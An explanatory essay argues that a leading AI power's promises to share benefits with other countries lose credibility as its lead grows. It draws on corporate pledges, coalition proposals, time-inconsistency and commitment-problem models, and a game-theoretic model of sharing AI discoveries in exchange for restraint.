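# Why a Dominant AI Power's Promise to Share Benefits Weakens as Its Lead Grows

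## What AI leaders have promised to share

AI benefit sharing means giving other countries computing power to develop advanced artificial intelligence, access to the finished systems, or part of the money earned from them. Sharing is an issue because few countries build the most capable systems. At the start of 2025, these were chiefly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. People elsewhere have reason to fear that the gains and the power will stay where the companies are.

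Many proposals for sharing AI's benefits rest on the same bargain. A country that is ahead in AI still needs things from others, such as chip-making machines, allies who enforce the same export controls, support for its safety rules, or a rival's decision not to sabotage its data centres. It cannot yet give much in return, because most of the gains lie in the future, so it promises to share later with countries that help it now or at least do not obstruct it.

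A promise to share benefits is hard to rely on because the partner delivers first and the leader delivers later, when it may no longer need anything from the partner. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent: it is the best choice for the actor who announces it at the time, but no longer the best when it comes due. A government can make the offer sincerely and still find, years later, that keeping it would bring only losses. This creates a commitment problem, in which a partner who foresees the change will decline to help and both sides miss a deal that would have left them better off.

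Here, the "leader" is the state or coalition ahead in AI, and a "partner" is any state, ally or rival, that the leader has promised a share of the benefits. The "lead" is how far the leader is ahead of the next state in AI, measured in time or capability. A "hegemon" is a state so much stronger than the others that they cannot force it to keep its word, even by acting together.

Some writers expect AI to produce a hegemon by giving one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to get its way against all other states and stay in that position. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for a military version of this advantage. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would have to raise military power too quickly for other states to match with their own projects, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence,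 so that the threat of retaliation no longer protected the weaker side. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions only for the sake of argument.

### Three things a leader can share

Dennis and colleagues sort benefit sharing by the stage of production at which the transfer happens.

- **Resources** are the inputs to AI development: computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Several states could, for example, pool computing power as they pooled money for particle physics at CERN, and then admit users by agreed criteria.
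- **Access** means use of finished systems, through an application, through a programming interface, or by downloading the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender, authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 so that other countries could buy American AI technology.
- **Financial proceeds** are money. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal of 2019, a developer would commit itself before it grew rich to give away a meaningful part of its profits above some very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output.

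Of these examples only the export finance is an existing programme, and it is tiny.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) divides benefit-sharing differently, into redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Non-proliferation limits sharing and is hardly something a partner receives, but it is relevant here because the plans for states described below nearly always offer a partner benefits in exchange for some of its freedom to build AI.

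### Promises by companies

OpenAI has made such promises the longest. Fortune (2026) found in the company's filings that one of its stated aims in 2016 and 2017 was for AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The first principle of its 2018 charter is headed "Broadly distributed benefits", without the word "evenly". In the charter, OpenAI commits to using for the benefit of all any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also commits to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power".

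OpenAI's charter names humanity as the beneficiary of its promise to share but leaves nearly everything else open. It does not specify what humanity will get or when, and it contains no remedy if OpenAI fails to deliver. OpenAI says its primary fiduciary duty, a legal term for the duty of a trustee, is to humanity, but the charter gives no beneficiary a way to enforce it. OpenAI could have been more specific. The benefits clause has no test like the one the charter suggests for another commitment, in which OpenAI agrees to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival project that comes close to building AGI first. There, the charter suggests that "close" could mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

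OpenAI once had a more exact mechanism. It capped its investors' returns at a high level, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit organisation. Dennis and colleagues note that by January 2025 the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to drop this model to attract investors. Nobody had yet lost a payment, so this was not a broken promise in the full sense, but it is a fair small-scale example of time inconsistency. The cap cost the company almost nothing while large profits were remote, and it became a burden as they became more likely.

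The newest statement, *Our principles* by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), is more candid. It lists "universal prosperity" among the company's principles, and Altman wants to give everyone access to AI systems with a great deal of computing power. The German technology outlet heise observed in *OpenAI redefines its mission* that the emphasis had moved towards economic questions since 2018. Altman leaves part of the task to governments, which he thinks may need new economic models if everyone is to share in the gains. He also reserves the right to change the principles, though he writes that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why it does so. He can imagine periods in which the company trades some of its users' empowerment for resilience against new risks. If the principles changed, the document would entitle a country that had relied on the current wording only to an explanation.

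OpenAI's competitors have made fewer enforceable promises. Google DeepMind's stated mission includes ensuring that AI benefits everyone. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh a public purpose against stockholders' interests but does not require it to hand over profits above any threshold. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, no company in the AI supply chain other than OpenAI had ever had a structure that required this. The promise to benefit everyone also had geographic limits in practice, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia, Iran and several smaller states.

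### Plans for a leading coalition

Three essays from 2024 discuss sharing by states rather than companies. Each draws on nuclear history, when the United States offered other countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and asked them to forgo nuclear weapons. The essays usually cite "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's address to the United Nations in December 1953. They differ most on when the sharing begins.

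Of the proposals in this section, *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has sharing begin the latest. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to reach superintelligence with a healthy lead, say two years. Only once it is clear that the United States will "decisively win" should it offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs. In return, they would accept non-proliferation and safety norms. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they will know they have lost, and he wants to make the offer because a losing side might otherwise try a last-ditch attack.

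He names no consequence for the United States if it breaks the deal. The omission is odd, because a few paragraphs earlier he dismisses a treaty between the two powers as fanciful, since a few months' lead might be decisive and each side would gain too much by breaking out. Waiting until the United States has won would prevent only China from breaking out. The United States could still drop the deal whenever it liked.

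The credibility of Aschenbrenner's offer matters even though China would be losing, because China could attack instead of accepting a doubtful promise as better than none. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed state that sees a rival nearing a decisive advantage may judge a limited strike on data centres and chip plants to be worth the risk. The offer is supposed to prevent such a strike, but the less China believes it, the more attractive a strike becomes.

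Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would start sharing earlier and gradually include more countries. In a passage from *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in the Journal of Political Risk article *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he describes a coalition of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. There is no single date for sharing, since each country would join when it is ready to give that support. The worst adversaries would join last, after the coalition has isolated them.

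The physicist Max Tegmark has attacked this strategy as contrary to American interests. According to Tegmark, Amodei and the RAND Corporation call it an "entente", while others in private prefer "hegemony". The difference matters to partners, because members of an entente join by agreement and can threaten to leave, whereas a hegemon can manage without them. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei calling the outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without a rival. That outcome is close to the decisive strategic advantage defined above.

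The plan with the most machinery is that of O'Keefe (2024), a legal scholar who had earlier worked at OpenAI. In *Chips for Peace* he proposes that the United States and its allies found a club with three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits, and deny dangerous capabilities to outsiders, partly through export controls on chips. The states that gain most from AI by default would have to contribute to programmes for the others, especially members in the Global South. The recipients would help to design the programmes and could choose among several kinds of help:

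- subsidised access to frontier models, and assistance in adapting them to local needs
- dedicated computing capacity for running models
- training and other capacity-building at home
- cash

O'Keefe gives no schedule for the sharing, but he presents it as compensation for the burdens of membership, which implies that members should receive benefits while they bear those burdens. This improves on sharing benefits after victory, because a partner whose benefits stopped could also stop complying.

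O'Keefe's text is also the only one of these that states a penalty. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier hardware and software. That is a serious threat to a country that imports both, but a much weaker one to the United States, where the leading developers and cloud companies are. O'Keefe also counts the United States among those who would detect and remedy other members' lapses. He suggests that members establish procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful among them, but does not work out what these would be. He wants the benefit-sharing scheme to be robust against a recipient that defects and keeps the chips and model weights. He asks for no similar safeguard against a leader that ends the benefits while keeping its partners' compliance, and he sets no specific penalty for an American breach.

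### What Washington and Beijing have offered

Governments' offers have been more modest than these plans and are due sooner. China made "shared benefits" one of the three fundamental principles of its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative includes support for AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries and access to AI products and services. The United States responded in 2024 with the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI and a pledge of $100 million to build capacity and widen access in developing countries. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that Google spent $191 million on computing power to train one model, Gemini Ultra.

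As described, both offers are development aid for the present. Neither gives anyone a claim on what a future winner of the AI race might earn, and both are aimed mainly at poorer countries, not the rival that Aschenbrenner hopes will show restraint in exchange for benefits. Foreign aid is the best available guide to how governments treat promises of this kind. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, and in 2023 five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that figure. The others faced no sanction that would have made them pay. Dennis and colleagues point out that if benefits are withdrawn, a country that had planned around them could end up more dependent than before.

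American policy advice in 2025 treated access as a bargaining tool. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the Trump administration to keep some form of country tiers for chip exports and to use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), another think tank, recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. Neither paper is government policy. The CNAS advice openly states that the partner's share must stay small enough to keep the leader ahead, a limit that a more generous promise would leave unstated.

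### Why a government can override a company

A company can share abroad only what its government allows it to export. The United States already controls the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, and in January 2025 it proposed conditions on exporting the weights of advanced models. OpenAI's commitment to all of humanity does not help a country that Washington bars from receiving a certain chip or model. A government can also tax the profits that a company plans to distribute, or become a developer itself. O'Keefe warns that states may commission, modify or build frontier systems because they believe national security requires it, and he expects states to be harder to regulate in that role than private firms.

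A government can override a company's promise, since no company's charter binds the state where it is based. But a company's promise can be easier to enforce, because a developer can sign a contract that a domestic court will uphold. For this reason, Dennis and colleagues think a windfall pledge is more likely to hold if it is legally binding from the start. Agreements between states often lack any comparable means of enforcement, but states have the authority to make the larger promise. A partner that wants a share of the leader's gains therefore needs a commitment from the government, even if the company has already signed one.

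## Why a leader's incentives change after it has won

Economists studying how governments manage their own economies explained time inconsistency in the 1970s. Political scientists later applied the same reasoning to states whose power is growing. A country about to win a decisive lead in AI is in that position.

### Plans that are best only when announced

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that a government usually does not do best by choosing, at every moment, the policy that is best from then on. This is true even if the government wants what the public wants and knows exactly what its policies will do, because people act today on what they expect it to do tomorrow.

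Patents are one example. To get inventors to spend money on research, a government promises them a temporary monopoly on whatever they invent. Once the invention exists, the monopoly only keeps the price up, so the best policy is to let anyone copy the invention. Inventors who expected the government to allow copying would not do the research. Governments avoid the problem by fixing the length of a patent in advance and sticking to it.

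In a second example, the government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and it announces that it will not pay for dams. Builders know that it will protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

Kydland and Prescott also give a short proof for two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ what people decide to do, and S the social objective that the government is trying to maximise. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on π₂. A government that settles π₂ in advance takes this into account. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as fixed, and so leaves this term out of its calculation:

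∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The term is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions, multiplied by what those decisions are worth to the government. The two ways of choosing lead to the same policy only if the term is zero. It cannot be zero for a leader that needs help, because the leader promises a share to change what the partner does beforehand.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if the government would still choose it at each date, given what has already happened and given that it will choose its later policies in the same way. By this definition, a leader that wins and then keeps everything is acting consistently, and its promise to share was the inconsistent plan. Even a leader that weighs the entire future correctly may break that promise, because by then its partner has already helped and no later decision can change that.

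Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because the problem arises even when all households are identical and want the same things, not just under a greedy despot or in a society with conflicting goals. A leader and its partner start from a worse position, since their interests do conflict. A government that cancels patents at least gives its own public cheaper goods, whereas a leader that cancels a partner's share benefits only itself.

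The solutions are also harder to apply. A government can ban building on the flood plain or set the length of a patent by law, but a partner state has no court that would hold the leader to such a rule.

### What a rising power can credibly promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) modeled how two states bargain when one is growing stronger and no one can enforce their agreements. The states divide something of value in every period. The rising state makes a demand, and the other either accepts it or fights a war that harms both. The rising state asks for as much as it can get without provoking a fight, so the other state's share depends on how well it could do by fighting.

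Let p be the rising state's chance of winning, c the other state's losses from fighting, and δ the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now. Once power has stopped shifting, the rising state demands a fraction p + c(1 − δ) of the total. If c is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, the rising state demands 55% when the two states are evenly matched (p = 0.5), which leaves the other state 45%. If p has risen to 0.9, it demands 95% and leaves 5%.

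Fearon assumes that both states' motives never change and that each understands the other's perfectly. The mistrust arises because the rising state will have a reason to break the deal and nothing to stop it.

Fearon's historical example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary that they would not push too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever its original intentions. Fearon uses this problem to explain preventive war, but a promise can fail in this way without any attack.

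*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition under which such bargains fail. In its model, two sides divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each can use its power to lock in a certain amount for itself, but this destroys part of the total, and the amount each can lock in changes over time. Let B be the present value of the whole stream, and M₁(t) and M₂(t) the amounts that sides 1 and 2 can lock in at time t. Side 1 is gaining power.

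To keep side 2 from using its power now, side 1 can hand over everything available in the current period, which is 1. Its promises about the future are worth less. Next period it will be able to secure M₁(t+1) on its own, and it would never settle for less, so it can credibly promise only what remains. The most that it can offer is therefore:

1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

If side 2 can lock in more than this, no promise will satisfy it. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition for the bargain to fail:

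δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side of the inequality measures how far power shifts towards side 1 in a single period. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total value minus what the two sides could each secure alone. The bargain fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

For example, let δ be 0.9, so B is 10, and suppose that side 1 can lock in 3 today and side 2 can lock in 5, which leaves a surplus of 2. If side 1 will be able to lock in 5 next period, the shift is 1.5 and a deal is possible, because side 1 can credibly offer 5.5, which is more than the 5 side 2 can lock in. If side 1 will be able to lock in 9 next period, the shift is 5.1 and side 1 can credibly offer only 1.9, so side 2 will refuse.

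The bracketed term in the offer, B − M₁(t+1), matters most for a future hegemon. Such a state will be able to secure almost everything without anyone's agreement, so M₁(t+1) is close to B and the term is close to zero. A state that everyone expects to become a hegemon can offer a share of what it has now in return for help, but it can credibly promise almost nothing of what it will have later.

In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell is cautious about how often bargains fail this way. He admits that the condition for failure seems to require a very large shift in power, which may look implausible, and he regards its practical importance as an open question. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, a setting very different from relations between great powers. There, parties that expect to lose control of a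 legislature tend to make their policies harder to reverse. The condition is more plausible for AI if one accepts the forecast of a decisive strategic advantage, because that forecast is a prediction of a very large and rapid shift in power. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly has less reason to think bargains will fail, although even then the leader cannot credibly promise more than Powell's limit.

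### Why the powerful cannot simply sell their restraint

If the partner's help is worth more to the leader than what the partner gives up by providing it, the two should in principle be able to agree on a price. Economists call this idea the Coase theorem. Applied to politics, it implies that people who can bargain without obstacles will agree on efficient policies, however bargaining power is distributed among them.

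*Why Not A Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) argues that the Coase theorem fails in politics because those who hold political power cannot commit to future actions the way two companies can with a contract. No outside agency can force them to comply. The same problem applies to any government's promises to its own citizens, and even more to a hegemon's promises to foreigners.

Powell's survey describes an example from Acemoglu's work with James Robinson on coups. A poor majority is in power during an economic slump, when a rich elite could easily overthrow it. To buy the elite off, the majority can cut this year's taxes to zero, but that may not be enough, so it also has to promise low taxes in future. Both sides know that the economy will probably recover, that the elite will then have too much to lose from a coup to threaten one, and that the majority will raise taxes again. The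 elite therefore stages its coup during the slump, because it won't be able to punish the majority for breaking the promise later. A country that supplies a leader with something essential during an AI race may be in the same position.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, tested whether people behave as this argument predicts. Commitment problems did prevent good outcomes, and players did better as a group when they had more ways to commit, even when one player had more of these ways than the other or when using them required a transfer of political power. The experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how large the effect would be between states. An experimenter can also give players a means of commitment, while nobody can do this for a hegemon.

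### A two-period model of the promise

A simple model of the argument has a leader and one partner. In the first period, the leader asks for help and promises a share, s, of whatever it gains by winning. In the second period, it has won and holds a surplus, V. It can now give the partner sV, or renege and suffer a loss, P, from whatever the partner can still inflict or withhold.

1. If the leader pays, it keeps V − sV.
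2. If it reneges, it keeps V − P.
3. It therefore pays only if sV is no greater than P, which means that s can be no greater than P/V.

The leader will hand over at most P, so the share of the surplus it can credibly promise is P/V, or all of it if P is greater than V. This agrees with Powell's limit. The leader can guarantee itself V − P by reneging, so it can credibly promise only the rest, V − (V − P) = P.

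The table shows what happens to a promise of 20% under different assumptions. The units are arbitrary.

| Surplus (V) | Cost of reneging (P) | Leader owes | Credible share (P/V) | Does the leader pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 30% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 30 | 200 | 3% | No |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 5% | No |
| 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 0.5% | No |

In the first row the promise holds, because the leader would give up 20 by keeping it and lose 30 by breaking it. In the last row the leader is ten times richer and has promised 200, but only 5 of that is credible. The middle rows change only one factor at a time, and they show that a promise can fail either because the surplus grows or because the partner's leverage shrinks.

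The credible transfer is the same in both rows where P is 30, and the same in both rows where P is 5, because it depends on what the partner can still do to the leader, not on how rich the leader becomes. Greater wealth makes a promise of a percentage harder to keep, because the amount due rises with V while the penalty for reneging may not. A promise of a fixed sum avoids this problem because the amount due stays the same. If the leader had promised 20 units instead of 20%, it would still pay in the second row. But the leader would break even a fixed promise if P fell below the promised sum.

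P is smaller than it may look, because it includes only what the partner would really do. Punishing the leader after it reneges will not bring back the lost share, so if punishment also hurts the partner, the partner may do nothing. A leader that expects this can treat P as zero. Fearon makes a similar point about the declining state in his model, which would be better off if it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in to larger demands. A threat to withhold something is usually more believable than a threat to inflict damage. For example, a partner that pays to produce goods and delivers them every month saves money when it stops.

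The model leaves out any value the leader places on future deals with this partner or others. P is larger when those deals matter to the leader.

### Why the partner refuses at the start

The partner can work this out before it agrees to anything. It first predicts the last decision, whether the leader will share the benefits or renege, and uses that prediction to decide whether to help.

Suppose that helping costs the partner 10 and would raise the leader's surplus from 900 to 1,000. P is 5, as in the last row of the table. The leader promises the partner 20% of the surplus, or 200. The partner sees that the leader will not pay 200 to avoid a loss of 5, and will at best offer a settlement of up to 5. The partner would be spending 10 to receive at most 5, so it refuses to help.

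Both sides lose from this. The partner's help would have been worth 100 to the leader and cost the partner 10, so any payment in between, such as 50, would have left both better off.

Raising the offer does not help. At 50% the leader would owe 500, but the partner would still expect no more than 5. Lowering the offer does not help either, because a promise of 0.5% is believable but does not cover the partner's costs. No percentage is both believable and worth accepting. A partner should therefore give little weight to how generous an offer sounds and ask what it will still be able to do if the leader does not pay.

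The partner may not know how the race will end. Suppose the leader's victory is equally likely to be modest (the first row) or overwhelming (the last). The partner can expect 20 from a modest victory and at most 5 from an overwhelming one. The average could be as much as 12.5, which is more than the cost of helping, so the partner might agree if it is willing to risk the leader winning by too much. The problem can arise even if the partner cannot predict the leader's behaviour exactly. In Kydland and Prescott's argument too, it is enough that people can partly foresee what the government will do.

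The leader could save the deal by paying at the start. A payment of 50 in the first period would not depend on trust, and in Powell's formula it is the part of the offer that is available now. But the leader may not have 50 to spare, since it is probably spending what it has on the AI race.

The leader could also leave its partner with enough power that reneging would hurt the leader. Fearon observes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength, and he interprets an old custom of European diplomacy this way. States that gained territory were expected to allow their rivals compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. In the two-period model, such a transfer raises P. It makes the leader's promise more believable by making the leader less dominant, which conflicts with the aim of a state that entered the race to dominate.

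### Whether great wealth makes generosity cheap

The argument so far assumes that the leader cares only about what it keeps. But real governments give some money away voluntarily, and a state made enormously rich by AI might hardly notice the cost of sharing. If so, the partner could rely on the leader's goodwill even when P is zero.

Economists often represent the declining value of extra wealth with a logarithm, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to welfare. On this assumption, a leader that gives up 10% of its wealth loses −ln(0.9), or about 0.105 units of welfare, whether it started with 100 or a million. A poor partner gains much more from the transfer. If a leader with 1,000 gives 100 to a partner with 10, the partner's wealth rises to 110 and its welfare increases by ln(11), or about 2.4 units.

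Let w be the weight the leader gives to the partner's welfare relative to its own. The leader prefers sharing to keeping everything if the partner's weighted gain, 2.4w, is greater than its own loss of 0.105, which requires a w of about 4.4%. If the leader has 10,000 and gives away 1,000, its own loss is still 0.105 but the partner gains more, so the required weight falls to about 2.3%. In both cases, the leader needs to care only a little about the partner to prefer sharing.

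This is a serious objection to the two-period model, where every unit of wealth is worth the same to the leader. In that model, with a weight of 4.4%, a gift that costs the leader 100 would be worth only 4.4 to it. But the 4.4% figure depends on the leader having to choose between paying 100 and paying nothing. A leader that nobody can compel may also pay only part of what it owes.

If the leader can choose the amount, it will stop giving when the next unit would reduce its own welfare by more than the weighted gain to the partner. With a weight of 4.4%, it stops at about 33, a third of the 100 it promised. It would need a weight of about 12% to give the full 100 willingly. Greater wealth lowers this figure only slightly for a promise of 10%, because the payment grows with the wealth. At a wealth of 10,000, the leader would still need a weight of about 11%, compared with about 1% if it had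 promised a fixed 100.

Foreign aid roughly shows how much weight governments put on foreigners' welfare in practice. If a country with an income of 50,000 per person chooses to give 0.7% of it, the United Nations target, to an equal number of people who have 1,000 each, the same logarithmic assumption implies that it puts a weight of about 2.7% on their welfare. Most rich countries give less than the target. Some of them may doubt that aid works, so they could care more about the recipients than the figure suggests, but the weight would have to be several times higher to support a promise of 10%.

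A government also has poor citizens of its own. If it gives their welfare full weight and the welfare of the partner state's people a weight of 4.4%, it will prefer to spend the next unit of wealth at home until its poorest citizens are about 23 times as rich as the partner's people. The logarithmic assumption may not suit a state's spending, because it describes wealth that people consume. A government that can turn each additional unit into more computing power or weapons may value the last unit nearly as much as the first.

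A promise that relies on goodwill also depends on later governments, because the one that made it may have left office by the time the payment is due, and its successors may care less about the partner. If each new government has a one-in-ten chance of caring too little to pay, the chance that five in a row will all pay is 59%. A generous government that foresees this has a reason to hand over as much as it can while in office, in a form its successors cannot take back. The American parties in Powell's survey similarly made their policies harder to undo when they expected to lose power.

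Finally, the calculation counts the partner's rise from 10 to 110 as a gain that the leader welcomes, which assumes that the leader does not fear what the partner might do with the additional 100.

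## How the size of the lead decides whether sharing lasts

Breaking a promise to share the benefits of AI is dangerous for the leader while its partner is close enough to overtake it. The leader can therefore credibly promise a larger share at that stage than it can once the partner is too far behind to catch up.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out when a deal between two such states would hold. In their model, the leader can share some of its discoveries, and the other state, the "laggard", can agree in return to stop competing. They labelled the paper a preliminary draft, and its numbers are illustrations of a mechanism, not estimates for real countries.

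### The race and the deal

Each state has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. The discoveries may belong to a state's companies, as long as the state can control who else gets them. Every period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a probability ν of making a discovery. It also has a probability φ of causing an accident, which costs both states λ.
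3. Both states learn whether one of them has reached transformative AI, a breakthrough so large that it ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries this will take, but each new one at the frontier has a chance θ of being the breakthrough.
4. The state that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries, if any, to share.

The leader gets α in every period from a discovery that only it has. Once both states have the discovery, each gets α/2, so the leader gives up α/2 in every later period by sharing it. The first state to reach transformative AI gains τ in each period from then on, and the other loses κ. Both states discount later payoffs by δ, as in Fearon's and Powell's models.

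Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. The leader can then be sure of winning, while the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, because only one state experiments and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tried.

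The two states punish cheating by returning to racing permanently, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. If the leader fails even once to share after a discovery, or the laggard does research even once, they never cooperate again.

### A lead that is neither too small nor too large

Stafford and Trager illustrate the result with these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor (δ) | 0.95 |
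| Chance that a period of research yields a discovery (ν) | 0.4 |
| Chance that a frontier discovery is transformative (θ) | 0.1 |
| Expected accident cost to each state from one state's research, per period (λφ) | 0.25 |
| Benefit of a basic discovery, per period (α) | 0.9 |
| Winner's prize, per period (τ) | 1 |
| Loser's loss, per period (κ) | 4 |

Only a gap of two discoveries allows a deal. The second column below, calculated from the same values, gives the laggard's chance of reaching transformative AI first if both states race from that gap.

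| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Refuses to stop | Would share | Race |
| 2 | 24% | Stops | Shares | Deal |
| 3 | 17% | Would stop | Refuses to share | Race |
| 10 | 1% | Would stop | Refuses to share | Race |

The laggard loses 1 for each period of research and expects to lose another 0.25 to its own accidents. Its chance of winning justifies these losses when the gap is one, but when the gap is two, it does better by accepting free knowledge and letting the leader win.

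The leader's choice is less obvious. By withholding a discovery, it keeps 0.45 a period that it would otherwise have given away. It gains this only once, because the laggard then goes back to research and learns about as fast as it did under the deal. The leader also becomes exposed to the laggard's accidents, which reduce its payoff by 0.25 a period, and to some risk of losing the race. That risk is large enough to make the leader keep its promise when the gap is two, but not when it is three.

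Without a deal, this laggard would race no matter how far behind it was. A period of research costs it 1.25 and yields, on average, knowledge worth about 3.4 over the long run, even if it has no hope of winning. If basic discoveries were worth much less, a distant laggard would give up without a deal, and the leader would not need to share anything. Stafford and Trager count that outcome as an avoided race, although the laggard gets nothing from it.

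Higher stakes can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's loss from 4 to 1 and change nothing else, no gap between the leader and the laggard sustains sharing. The laggard would now stop racing however far behind it was, but the leader has too little to fear from a race and always prefers not to share. In the original example, the leader shares because it would lose 4 in every period if the laggard won.

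### When accidents make the leader share at any distance

Even a leader with a large lead may keep sharing to prevent accidents, because a laggard with no hope of winning can still cause them if it does research. In the example, withholding gains a leader that is very far ahead 0.45 a period but exposes it to losses of 0.25 from accidents. If those losses exceeded 0.45, the leader would keep sharing even with a laggard a hundred discoveries behind.

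In the model, this is the leader's only reason to keep sharing with a partner that cannot catch up, and it applies only if a distant laggard takes risks. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Such a laggard would cause few accidents, so the leader would gain little by sharing with it to get it to stop. Stafford and Trager also leave out sabotage and war. A leader strong enough to shut down the laggard's laboratories might do that instead of sharing.

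### Why knowledge can work where money fails

The leader could also keep its knowledge to itself and pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Each discovery the leader makes then widens the gap. As the gap widens, the leader has less to fear from a race, and the most it would pay falls.

Suppose the leader would stop paying at a gap of ten, because a laggard that far behind would no longer bother to race. At a gap of nine, the laggard sees that the payments are about to stop, so it starts racing while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two states never make the deal. A single payment at the start can buy one-time help, but it fails here because the leader needs the laggard to hold back in every period, and the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

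Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because each transfer offsets the leader's latest discovery, so the gap stays the same. After fifty transfers, the laggard is as close to the leader as it was at the beginning, and its threat to re-enter the race is just as strong.

However, Stafford and Trager found cases in which sharing money and sharing knowledge both work, and others in which only sharing money does. Only sharing knowledge works when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, because the laggard can then predict fairly accurately when the payments will end. If discoveries are rare, even a leader one step from stopping may keep paying for so long that the laggard has no reason to leave the deal.

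Stafford and Trager also mention letting the laggard use the technology through a programming interface without learning how it works. They do not model this separately, but it is probably more like sharing money than sharing knowledge, because the laggard falls further behind in its ability to build AI while it uses the service.

### When neither side can see everything

So far, each state has known exactly what the other was doing. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption in two further versions of the model.

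In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. This keeps its chance of winning, but an accident would reveal the secret research. Under some parameter values the laggard would cheat, so the leader never agrees to share. Sharing lasts if, for example, transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or damaging.

In the other version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one at a time on a fixed schedule. Because discoveries come at random, the gap now changes unpredictably. If the leader makes too few discoveries for long enough, it may have nothing new to share. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so the deal collapses even though the leader was honest. Some deals of this kind are still worth making despite that risk.

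Slow detection also gives a cheater a head start. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that hold back for safety because each expects that speeding up would start a race. A company that speeds up in secret builds a lasting lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The paper suggests that evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay. The same delay would weaken a partner in a sharing deal, because by the time it learned that the leader was withholding discoveries, it would be further behind and its threat to race would deter the leader less.

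### The leader keeps the last discovery

In the worked example, the leader needs ten discoveries on average to reach transformative AI. Under the deal, it hands over an older discovery after each of the first nine and nothing after the tenth. The leader knows it has won before it decides whether to share, and neither state moves again. The laggard keeps the benefit of what it has received but loses 4 in every period from then on.

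The model therefore gives reason to expect sharing before one side becomes dominant, but not after. Aschenbrenner's plan would start sharing in that later period, once the United States has decisively won. A partner offered Stafford and Trager's deal should value it only for what it would receive before the other side becomes dominant. Even those benefits may be worth less than the model implies, because Stafford and Trager assume that the winner cannot take back or devalue the knowledge it has shared.

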